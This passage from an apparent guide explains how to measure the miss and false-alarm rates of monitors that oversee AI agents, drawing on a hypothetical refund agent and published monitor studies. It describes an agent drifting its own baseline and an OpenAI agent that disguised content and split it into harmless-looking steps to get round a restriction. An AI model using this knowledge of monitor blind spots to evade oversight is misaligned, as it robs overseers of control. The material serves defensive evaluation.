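RATION sets new limits for each task, so an increase during one refund doesn't carry over to the next. But the limits could drift over months if the shop recalculated them from its latest logs. An agent that made slightly more calls each month would raise its own 95th percentile, just as the drifting approval rate raised its rolling baseline. The shop can avoid this by calculating the limits only from runs that people have reviewed, and by comparing each new set of limits with the original set as well as the previous set.

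## False alarm and miss rates: how to estimate them

A monitor's false alarm rate is easier to measure than its miss rate, because reviewers open only the flagged cases. The refund shop learns about most false alarms within days but may never learn about the monitor's misses.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". Suppose a hospital biopsies only patients with a positive blood test. Every cancer it confirms is then in a patient who tested positive, so the test appears to miss no cancers.

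The shop can make the same mistake with a monitor that looks for wrongful refunds. If reviewers open only flagged cases and confirm 120 violations, the measured miss rate is 0%, whatever the true rate is. Adding violations found in other ways helps less than it seems to. If the accounts department finds 6 wrongful refunds that the monitor missed, the measured miss rate becomes 6/126, or 4.8%. But accountants find only what looks odd in the accounts, so the true rate could be ten times as high.

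Published miss rates can have the same flaw. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, so the measured miss rate of 17% is probably too low. But this isn't certain, because a classifier may catch things that a bored or busy employee overlooks.

When violations are rare, a few unrecognized ones hardly change the false alarm rate, though they can make up most of the misses. Anthropic measured its 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls and does not say whether anyone checked that all of them were harmless. If 10 of them were real violations, the classifier would have caught about 8, so 8 of its roughly 40 blocks would have been correct and the false alarm rate would be about 0.32%.

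### A month of the refund agent

The remedy is to review some cases that the monitor did not flag. In a hypothetical month, the refund agent makes 15,000 decisions. The monitor flags 300, and reviewers confirm that 120 are wrongful refunds. The shop then draws 500 of the 14,700 unflagged cases at random, and reviewers decide them again without seeing the agent's decision. They find 5 wrongful refunds, or 1%. If the same share applies to all 14,700, the monitor missed about 147 wrongful refunds.

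| | Violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| **Not flagged** | about 147 | about 14,553 | 14,700 |
| **Total** | about 267 | about 14,733 | 15,000 |

The miss rate is therefore 147/267, or about 55%. The false alarm rate is 180/14,733, or 1.2%, and precision is 40%.

The 55% miss rate is very uncertain because it depends on only five cases. With 5 out of 500, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share is 0.33% to 2.3%. This means between 48 and 341 missed refunds, and a miss rate between 29% and 74%. The false alarm rate stays at 1.2% across this range.

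Even if the sample had contained no violations, the monitor could still have missed some. If the true share of violations is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no violations in a sample of 500, the share could still be 0.6%. At that share, the monitor would have missed about 88 wrongful refunds and caught 120, for a miss rate of 42%.

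To estimate the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points, the shop would have to review roughly 2,100 unflagged cases. It could reach that number by pooling about four months of samples, provided that neither the agent nor the monitor changed during that time. It can also stop reviewing refusals, since a refused request can't be a wrongful refund. If 3,300 of the unflagged cases are refusals, drawing the whole sample of 500 from the other 11,400 makes the estimate about 12% more precise.

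The sample of unflagged cases has to be random. Violations are more common among cases that scored just below the alarm threshold, so if reviewers favor those cases and apply the violation rate they find to all unflagged cases, they will greatly overestimate the misses. The shop can sample these cases more heavily only if it estimates the misses in each group separately and then adds them up.

### What counts as one case

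Both error rates depend on whether a case is defined as an action, a session or a day. If a gate has a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% in a session with 50 harmless actions and 55% in a session with 200. A developer who thinks in sessions will therefore find the gate far more intrusive than the rate per action suggests.

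The miss rate usually moves in the other direction. Suppose the gate misses 17% of unauthorized actions and a session contains three of them. If the misses are independent, the gate misses all three in only 0.5% of such sessions. But the misses may well be correlated, because a classifier that misreads the user's consent once will probably misread it again. The rate per session could then stay close to 17%. Catching a later action may also be too late if the first has already deleted the data.

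Errors should be counted in the unit that somebody acts on, which for the shop is a single refund, because a reviewer opens one refund at a time. Counting by day makes the refund monitor look too good. The agent pays about nine wrongful refunds a day, and the chance that the monitor misses all nine is about 0.5%. But nearly every day contains a violation, so an alarm that rang every morning would score even better.

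Repeated tests raise a similar problem. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a gate for web applications that checks who owns a record before letting a user open or change it. In the main test, the gate blocked all 150 attacks, which consisted of five scenarios run 30 times each. If all 150 attacks were independent, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 2% by the rule of three, but with only five independent attacks it would be 45%.

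Ndebugre acknowledges that intervals over repeated runs measure consistency, not how well the gate would handle new attacks. Other tests covered further applications and 180 altered attack requests, none of which got through, so 45% is probably much too pessimistic, though the 150 runs alone don't justify 2%.

### Intervals for small counts

A common way to calculate an interval for a share is the Wilson score interval. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, gives the formula for *k* errors in *n* cases:

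[*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula takes the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. With no errors, its interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the rate were known perfectly. Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) instead.

For Anthropic's miss rate, *k* is 9 and *n* is 52. The middle of the interval is 10.92/55.84, or 19.6%, and the margin is 10.2 points, which gives the range of 9% to 30% mentioned earlier.

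Anthropic's miss rate of 6.6% after the first stage is harder to interpret, because no whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%. Three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. An average over several runs could produce this figure, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. With either three or four misses, the interval would lie between 2% and 18%, which overlaps with the interval for both stages. Because both figures come from the same 52 actions, and the second stage can add misses but never remove any, the overlap is no reason to think that the second stage may be harmless.

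Readers should be most cautious about results that show zero errors. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tested a gate for AI agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software packages and sending email. The gate blocked none of them with the default settings and 18 with the strictest. Ndebugre replayed 1,732 legitimate requests, and the gate blocked none.

| Published result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
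|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: 9 of 52 overeager actions missed** | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| **Anthropic: about 40 of 10,000 real calls blocked** | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| **Fokou, default: 0 of 50 legitimate actions blocked** | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| **Fokou, strictest: 18 of 50 legitimate actions blocked** | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| **Ndebugre: 0 of 1,732 legitimate requests blocked** | 0% | 0% to 0.22% |

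Fokou's 0% is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate well above Anthropic's 0.4%. The rate could be 7%, for example, which would mean 70 wrongful blocks a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions daily.

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.17% for Ndebugre's result, compared with Wilson's 0.22%. Both are valid, but the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit, while a two-sided interval splits that risk equally between the upper and lower limits. For the refund sample, Wilson's formula puts the monitor's miss rate between 34% and 74%, while the exact method gives 29% to 74%. The exact interval is usually wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage. A shop that publishes an interval should name the method it used.

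No formula can correct for differences between the test and real use. Ndebugre's requests came from a script, and the paper warns that real traffic may contain rare legitimate requests that the script does not. Fokou's default settings skip one of the gate's classifiers for seven types of action on which that classifier often raised false alarms. If the 50 test cases helped to identify those types, the same cases can't give an unbiased estimate of the remaining false alarm rate. The intervals account only for sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

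### When violations are rare

With Anthropic's error rates and one violation per 1,000 actions, only about 17% of a gate's blocks are correct, as calculated earlier. That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence, as other base rates show:

| Violations | Real alarms per 100,000 actions | False alarms per 100,000 actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 83 | 400 | 17% |
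| **1 in 10,000** | 8 | 400 | 2% |

When 1 in 1,000 cases is a violation, catching every violation would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 29%. A developer who wants reviewers to trust the alarms should therefore reduce false alarms first, although the classifier would still miss the same 17 violations.

The same arithmetic makes precision on a test set misleading. If half of the test cases were violations, this gate would have a precision of 99.5%. Error rates carry over to a different base rate much better than precision does, provided the cases are otherwise similar.

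### When the reviewers make mistakes

So far the reviewers have always been right. In reality they overlook some violations and object to some acceptable cases. If the true share of violations is *p*, and the reviewers have a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share they report is *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

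true share = (reported share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

Suppose the shop's reviewers miss 10% of wrongful refunds and wrongly object to 0.5% of acceptable ones. They judged 40% of the flagged refunds wrongful, and correcting for their errors raises this to 44%, or 132 refunds. They judged 1% of the unflagged sample wrongful, and the correction lowers this to 0.56%, or 82 refunds instead of 147. The monitor's estimated miss rate falls from 55% to 38%.

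If reviewers wrongly object to one acceptable case in 200, correcting for this changes little among the alarms but removes almost half of the estimated misses. If they wrongly objected to 1% of acceptable cases, we would expect them to report about 5 violations in 500 cases even if there were none. The easiest safeguard is to have a second reviewer check the five reported violations. This removes most of the wrong objections, though it can't find violations that the first reviewer overlooked.

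The correction is tempting when a language model does the reviewing, because a model can judge all 14,700 unflagged cases. Suppose the model misses 20% of violations and wrongly marks 3% of acceptable cases as violations. If 1% of the unflagged cases are violations, it will mark 3.77% of them, or 554 cases. Without the correction, that count would put the monitor's miss rate at 82%. The correction gives (3.77 − 3)/0.77 = 1%, the true share of violations among the unflagged cases.

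But the shop has to know the judge's 3% false alarm rate very precisely. If it tests the judge on 500 acceptable cases and finds 15 wrong flags, the true rate could be from 1.8% to 4.9%. The corrected estimate of wrongful refunds the monitor missed is about 370 at the low end of that range and below zero at the high end. People could have spent the same effort reviewing 500 unflagged cases, which narrowed the estimate to between 48 and 341 without any judge. When violations are rare, the language model's verdicts add almost no information, even in large numbers.

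The correction can fail in three ways:

- The reported share is lower than *f*, so the estimate is negative. The usual practice is to report zero, which hides the fact that the data can't answer the question.
- *m* and *f* add up to nearly 100%. The judge is then hardly better than a coin toss, and the formula divides by almost nothing.
- The judge's error rates come from different cases. The violations among unflagged cases are those that the monitor missed, so they are probably harder than average. If the judge catches only 40% of them, not the 80% it caught in testing, the corrected estimate is about 71 missed refunds when the true number is 147.

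The last failure is the most dangerous because the result looks reasonable. It is also likely when the judge and the monitor run on similar models.

### Choosing a threshold

Since a stricter alarm threshold trades false alarms for misses, the best setting depends on what each error costs.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for such a choice. The method turns each run of an agent into a sequence of activities, such as search, edit and execute. From past runs it learns which activity can follow which, and builds a map with one state per activity plus a starting state. As a new run moves through the map, a simple monitor tracks the cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops, and raises an alarm when the rate gets too high. The monitor is meant to predict task failure rather than detect broken rules, but the trade-off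 is the same.

The researchers tested the monitor on runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs. The published percentages correspond to 400 test runs, of which 337 failed and 63 succeeded. The last two columns of the table show a weighted total of the monitor's errors, counting each missed failure as 1 and each false alarm as 10 or 20. A false alarm might be worse than a missed failure if, for example, the monitor stops a run that would have fixed the bug.

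| Alarm threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag every run** | 337 (100%) | 63 | 84.3% | 630 | 1,260 |
| **0.750** | 287 (85.2%) | 45 | 86.4% | 500 | 950 |
| **0.842** | 220 (65.3%) | 23 | 90.5% | 347 | 577 |
| **0.917** | 131 (38.9%) | 6 | 95.6% | 266 | 326 |
| **0.957** | 38 (11.3%) | 0 | 100% | 299 | 299 |
| **Flag no run** | 0 | 0 | – | 337 | 337 |

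If a false alarm is 10 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is 0.917. If it is 20 times as bad, the best threshold is 0.957. Lowering the threshold from 0.957 to 0.917 catches 93 more failures but adds 6 false alarms, or about 16 failures per false alarm. The next step down catches only about 5 per false alarm. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the number of additional failures caught per added false alarm is greater than the number of times worse a false alarm is than a miss. If both errors are equally bad, the best choice is to stop every run, a result that reflects how often the agent fails more than how well the monitor works.

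Cho and colleagues recommend the 0.750 setting for alerting a human operator, because it catches 85.2% of failures at 86.4% precision. But 84.3% of the runs fail, so flagging every run would be almost as precise and would catch every failure. At 0.750 the monitor flags 45 of the 63 successful runs, a false alarm rate of 71%. If a better agent failed in only 10% of its runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 12%.

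The 0.957 setting is more useful for stopping runs automatically. It raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs, but by Wilson's formula its false alarm rate could still be almost 6%. Alarms also come later at strict settings, on average 39% of the way through a run at 0.750 and 59% at 0.957, so each correct alarm saves less work. An exact calculation would give early catches more weight.

Fokou's default setting let 3 of 280 simulated attacks through, while the strictest setting stopped all 280 but blocked 36% of legitimate actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is an attack, then in 100,000 actions the strictest setting stops about one more attack and blocks about 36,000 more legitimate actions. The strictest setting makes sense only where one successful attack would be worse than tens of thousands of interruptions. That might be true for an agent with access to a power station, but surely not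 for one that writes marketing emails.

The threshold often depends on how many cases staff can review. If the shop's staff can review 800 cases a month, the shop can set the threshold so that about 300 refunds trigger an alarm and keep 500 reviews for the random sample of unflagged cases. A much smaller sample would leave the miss rate too uncertain to show whether the monitor works. If the shop reviews only 100 unflagged cases and finds one violation, for example, the miss rate could be anywhere from 18% to 87%. A manager will still be tempted to shrink the sample, because reviewers find violations in 40% of the alarms but only 1% of the sampled cases.

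### Estimating misses from two detectors

A second detector can reveal misses without a random sample. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose the warehouse opens returned parcels and finds 40 wrongful refunds in the month, such as boxes that contain a brick. The monitor had flagged 18 of these 40, or 45%. If the warehouse's finds are typical of all wrongful refunds, the monitor catches 45% of them and misses 55%. Since it caught 120 in total, there must have been about 120/0.45, or 267. In general,

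estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

The 40 violations found give a range of 40% to 69% for the miss rate. This is narrower than the range from the random sample of 500, because only 5 of those 500 cases were violations. Unlike the random sample, however, this method assumes that being found by one detector doesn't make a violation more or less likely to be found by the other.

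That assumption usually fails, because some violations are easier to find by any method. Suppose 100 of the 267 wrongful refunds are blatant and 167 are subtle. The monitor catches 90% of the blatant ones and 18% of the subtle ones, or 120 in total. The warehouse catches 30% of the blatant ones and 6% of the subtle ones, or 40 in total. Most of what the warehouse finds is blatant, so the monitor has flagged about 29 of the 40. The shop would estimate that there were 166 wrongful refunds and that the monitor missed 28% of them, about half the true miss rate of 55%.

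The opposite error can occur if the warehouse skips parcels that the monitor has already flagged. The overlap then shrinks, and the monitor looks worse than it is. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

The shop can test the assumption by comparing the overlap across different kinds of refund. In the example, the monitor flagged 27 of the warehouse's 30 blatant cases but only about 2 of its 10 subtle ones. Applying the formula to each group separately gives estimates of 100 blatant and 150 subtle refunds. The total of 250 is much closer to the truth, but the estimate for the subtle group is based on only two cases. Grouping also doesn't help with violations that neither detector can find, such as the return of a convincing counterfeit.

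### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI made such a claim in March 2026 about the monitor that watches its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor as a language model that reads an agent's messages, reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the end of a session and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed.

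In capture-recapture terms, the employees are the second detector, and the monitor found every violation they found. The estimated total number of violations therefore equals the number the monitor caught, so the monitor appears to have missed none.

The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of reports, which Tarre's article does not give. Even if the employees' reports were a random sample of all violations, 10 reports without a miss would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate at 26%. With 30 reports the limit would be about 10%, and with 100 about 3%.

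The bigger problem is that the employee reports and the monitor's flags are probably not independent. Employees probably report the most visible misconduct, which a monitor that reads the whole conversation should also find easily. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that was denied access tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and splitting it into harmless-looking steps, but eventually switched to a permitted method. An employee who saw only the finished work would have had little reason to report anything. If the monitor also missed a case like this, the case would appear on neither list, and the overlap between the lists would still be perfect.

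The claim is therefore good evidence that the monitor rarely misses what employees notice, but weak evidence about anything else. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic without more targeted tests.

The monitor's design also builds in verification bias. People see only the conversations that the monitor flags, which OpenAI defends as a way to limit human review of private conversations. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves the unflagged conversations unexamined. OpenAI could ask employees for permission to review a random sample of theirs, though the sample would have to be enormous. Suppose the monitor covered 10 million runs and missed 1,000 violations, or 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 30,000 unflagged runs without finding a violation before they could rule out that many misses. For violations this rare,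 it takes far less work to plant some and count how many the monitor catches.

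## Testing a monitor with planted cases

A planted case is a known violation that the shop inserts to test whether the monitor catches it. Real violations are rare, but the shop can choose how many cases to plant. If it plants 100 and the monitor misses 20, the miss rate on planted cases is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 13% to 29%.

### From writing a case to deleting it

Breast cancer screening offers a complete example. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of them showed cancer. The refund shop can follow the same six steps:

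1. Write the violation and record the right answer in advance. In the hospital, biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the healthy women had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.
2. Insert it in ordinary traffic. The hospital added cases so slowly that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.
3. Keep it harmless. The shop can direct planted payments to a test account that never pays out. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, itself a planted test, the dangerous command was only text on the screen.
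4. Hide it from those tested. The mammograms carried invented names and numbers, and no radiologist reported recognizing one. The radiologists had agreed to take part, so they knew about the study but not which cases belonged to it.
5. Score it. The shop should set a deadline, say 24 hours, after which a missing alarm counts as a miss.
6. Remove it from the records. The hospital kept the planted cases out of its official reports. The shop has to take them out of its accounts and also out of the monitor's baselines, or the monitor will learn to treat violations as normal.

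The list of planted cases should stay outside the trace, because a label such as "test order" would reveal a planted case to a language model as easily as to a person.

To test the monitor, the shop writes a trace in which the agent has already made a mistake, and feeds it to the monitor along with the real traces. Planting only an invalid request is not enough, because if the agent refuses it, the monitor has nothing to catch.

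### A pair for each failure

A monitor that flags everything would catch every planted violation. Each violation therefore needs an acceptable twin that differs from it only in the detail that matters:

| Failure | Planted violation | Acceptable twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut** | The agent pays without querying the policy service, and the trace points to no earlier reading | The agent pays without querying the policy service, but the trace points to a permitted reading from that morning |
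| **Leniency** | The agent approves a return requested on day 31 by a customer with no right to an extension | The agent approves the same return, requested on day 30 |
| **Privilege creep** | A permission has been idle for 100 days, and its project has ended | A permission has been idle for 100 days, but it has an owner and a scheduled use next month |

In the first pair, a monitor that only counts queries to the policy service would flag both cases, correctly for the shortcut but wrongly for the twin.

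The second pair tests the person or model that re-decides approvals. It doesn't test a chart of the approval rate, because one late return won't move it. To test the chart, the shop can plant a shift in a copy of its old records by turning 22 refusals a day into approvals, 12 of valid requests and 10 of invalid ones. This raises the approval rate from 78% to 82.4%, and the CUSUM described earlier should trigger an alarm after about three days.

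The shop pairs that shift with a second copy, in which it replaces 26 invalid requests a day with valid ones and leaves the agent's standard unchanged. The approval rate rises by the same amount as in the first copy, so the chart raises an alarm for both. Given enough reviews, a monitor based on reviewed samples should react only to the first.

The planted permission in the third pair grants real access, so it should open nothing but an empty test folder. A detector with a 90-day window takes 90 days to test, unless the shop enters an old last-use date in a copy of the permission list. That is quicker, but it doesn't test whether the system records the last use correctly.

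The monitor passes a pair only if it flags the violation and clears the twin. A monitor that flags everything or nothing passes no pairs. One that flags cases at random with probability *q* passes *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The false alarm rate on twins will usually be higher than the rate on real traffic, because most acceptable refunds don't closely resemble unacceptable ones. A monitor that wrongly flags 20% of the twins might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary refunds. The shop should report the two rates separately.

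### Fictional threats at the airport

Many airports routinely plant threats using threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners spot a prohibited item, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, they examine the image again with the fictional item removed, because the bag may also contain a real threat.

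In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

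The screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones. Tests with planted threats therefore distinguish good screeners from weak ones but underestimate how much every screener misses.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many planted threats a fair comparison of screeners requires. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, took about 100 threats per screener at first but 189 by the last six months. By then the average score had risen so far that most screeners looked alike. They may have improved or come to recognize the images, and the data can't show which. The shop should expect the same if its reviewers keep seeing the same planted refunds, so it should retire the ones that everybody catches.

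Some planted threats also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that 34% of the images had a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario. The share was 8% for threats inside a bag and 65% for threats placed on loose items in a tray. A screener may spot such an image because of the editing rather than the gun. Planted refunds could have similar flaws, such as invented customers who all opened their accounts on the same day.

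Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because, for bags without a planted threat, the system gave only the total number that screeners had rejected. Many of those rejections were correct because the bags broke rules, such as the limit on liquids. The researchers suggest also showing screeners prepared images of harmless bags, on which any alarm would be false. They warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. Refund reviewers could likewise dismiss an obvious violation as another test, so the shop should wait until they have fully dealt with a case before telling them whether it was planted.

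### Why too many planted cases flatter the reviewers

People are more likely to miss things that they rarely see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects such as tools among overlapping photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't cure the problem, since *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same effect in people who had just been trained.

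The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in their normal work. Months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected cancer. The two readings differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew that the second one was a study. Evans and colleagues reply that real patients should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic.

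A test with too many planted cases therefore makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its reviewers overlook a wrongful refund in the monthly sample of 500 unflagged cases, about 5 of which are violations. Adding 100 planted violations in one month would raise the share of violations from 1% to 17.5%, and the reviewers would soon expect one every few files. Adding ten violations and ten twins a month keeps the share at about 3%, but it takes ten months to test reviewers on 100 planted violations.

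The difference also affects the estimate of the monitor's misses, because the shop uses the reviewers' miss rate to correct that count. With the reviewers' false alarm rate of 0.5% from the earlier example, the estimate is about 84 refunds a month if reviewers miss 12% of violations and about 106 if they miss 30%. Radiologists' error rates may not carry over to refunds, but the shop would make this kind of mistake if it tested its reviewers on files of which half were violations.

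Planting many cases indefinitely may keep the shop's reviewers alert, but mainly to violations like the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. Mixing in extra trials that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find the rare Ts in the other trials. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra trials contained it.

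One kind of violation can also be much rarer than violations overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game in which players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see a planted late return every week may therefore still miss a counterfeit if counterfeits rarely appear.

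This effect applies to people. A rule or classifier that processes each case separately has no information about how common violations are, so the number of planted cases shouldn't change its results. That number could matter for a language model that processes many cases in one batch, or for a monitor that sets its limits from recent traffic.

### The Apollo pilot

In 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's auto mode with synthetic violations in a two-week pilot. Anthropic reports that Apollo shared one set of cases, Anthropic then hardened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a held-out set that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the held-out set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the cases it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

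The held-out set matters because a developer can improve a classifier's score on cases they have seen without improving it on new ones. If Anthropic had added a rule for each shared case, the classifier would have caught those cases and perhaps no others. Anthropic doesn't give the original miss rate for the held-out set separately, but suppose it was 12 in every 100 cases. The classifier would now miss about 6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88. The total of 8 is close to the 7% for both sets, which suggests that most of the improvement carries over to new cases.

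The loss of 2% is a reason for some caution, because the same two changes would have raised the miss rate if the classifier had originally missed fewer than about 4% of the cases. A repair that helps on hard cases can therefore make the monitor worse on a set it already handled well.

The 12% and 7% figures are not miss rates on real traffic. Apollo built the cases to find the classifier's weak points, which could make them harder to catch than ordinary violations. But Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, which could make them easier to catch, since auto mode's known misses mostly involve unclear consent rather than obvious malice.

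Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the pilot. The classifier may have missed fewer violations only because it had become stricter, and only tests on acceptable twins could rule that out.

### Running silently before blocking

Planted cases can't show how often a new gate would block payments that real customers are owed. The shop can measure this by running the gate silently on every real payment, recording its decisions but blocking nothing. Suppose that in one month the gate would have blocked 60 of 12,000 payments, and reviewers find that the shop owed 45 of them. The gate's precision is 25% (15 of 60), and switching it on would delay 45 legitimate payments a month. The shop can adjust the threshold before the gate affects any customers.

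Silent running also preserves evidence, because the shop still pays the refund, the parcel arrives, and the warehouse can open it to check whether a block would have been right. If the gate blocks the refund, the customer may never send the parcel back, and the shop may never find out.

A silent gate lets violations through as well, so the shop should keep its old controls running in the meantime. The shop also can't learn from a silent gate how the agent would respond to a block, and it still needs to randomly sample the cases the gate would have allowed.

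### Replaying recorded proposals

Replay is quicker than silent running. The shop records what the agent proposed and later runs the same proposals through each of several gates, so any difference in the results comes from the gates.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used replay in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a study of gates that check an action at the moment it takes effect. An agent may read a record, plan a change, and act after somebody else has altered the record. Only some alterations make the planned action unsafe. For example, if an agent plans to publish a dataset that has passed its checks, publishing becomes unsafe if the data then fail a later check, but remains safe if someone only adds an audit note.

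The researchers built such pairs for sixteen operations and compared three gates:

- The *epoch guard* blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
- The *version guard* blocks it if the record in question has changed.
- The *predicate guard* blocks it only if the conditions that make the action safe no longer hold.

Researchers collected 3,456 proposals from three small language models and put each through every gate. Without a gate, 39.3% of the decisions led to an unsafe change. With any of the three gates, none did, as long as the system itself tracked the version number. When the version guard relied on the number the agent supplied, 4.9% of the decisions were unsafe, because some agents gave a wrong number that happened to match the altered record.

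The three gates did equally well on misses but differed on the harmless twins. In a companion test with scripted proposals, the epoch guard blocked 100% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, the version guard blocked 80%, and the predicate guard blocked none.

Replaying an agent's first proposal doesn't show what the agent does after a block, so Zheng and colleagues tested that separately. When the agents learned only that the version had changed, and then read a copy of the record that could be out of date, they tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks. When they learned which condition had failed and the current value, the share fell to 1.6%. The wording of a refusal can therefore change how often a gate has to block unsafe actions.

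### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one version of the agent and one version of the monitor. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that evidence about AI agents needs to be updated after deployment, because their behavior can drift with memory, updates and new ways of working. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether validation continues to hold over time.

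The shop should repeat its planted tests whenever it changes the monitor or the agent's model, instructions or tools, even slightly. For example, if an update renames the "policy read" event, a monitor that looks for the old name will flag every refund.

Testing the monitor on the same cases before and after a change lets the shop count the gains and losses separately. Suppose the monitor misses 10 of 100 planted violations before an update and 10 after it. The miss rate is the same, but the monitor may now be catching five of the old misses and missing five violations that it caught before. If the five new misses are large payments, the update has made things worse.

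A fixed set of planted cases becomes less useful for measuring the miss rate over time, because people repair the monitor until it catches those cases. The shop can keep half of its pairs with someone who doesn't maintain the monitor, as Apollo did, and write new pairs after each round of repairs.

Some changes come without notice, such as when a vendor updates a model. Planting one violation a day provides a simple warning. If the monitor normally misses 20% of planted violations, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.8%, so three in a row would justify a full test.

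### Violations that nobody imagined

The main objection to planted cases is that they resemble the violations their writers imagined. If the people who built the monitor also write the cases, they will plant the violations they had in mind when they built it, and the monitor will do well on the test.

In the scripted test by Zheng and colleagues, the predicate guard let through no unsafe changes when its rules covered the hazard. The researchers then added five hazards outside those rules, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use. The predicate guard let through all five in every trial. The cruder epoch and version guards each stopped three of them, because they block changes without evaluating why a change might matter. A team that chose its guard using only the original planted cases would have picked the predicate guard without learning that it missed hazards the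 cruder guards caught.

Having outsiders write some of the planted cases helps, and so does copying real violations that the monitor missed and changing the details. Neither removes the problem, because outsiders' imaginations are also limited and the organization can copy only the violations it has found.

A planted test doesn't have to represent every violation to be useful. If the monitor misses a planted shortcut, it has a fault that the shop can repair, however unusual the case was. Buser and colleagues found that scores on planted threats predicted who would do better against real ones, even though the scores overstated performance. The shop can therefore rely on planted cases more for comparing two monitors, or the same monitor in March and June, than for estimating how many wrongful refunds get through.

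Estimating the monitor's miss rate on real violations still requires the random sample of unflagged cases. If the monitor misses 20% of the planted violations but 55% of the real ones, the planted cases are too easy to detect, and the violations that reviewers found in the sample are the best examples to base the next set on.
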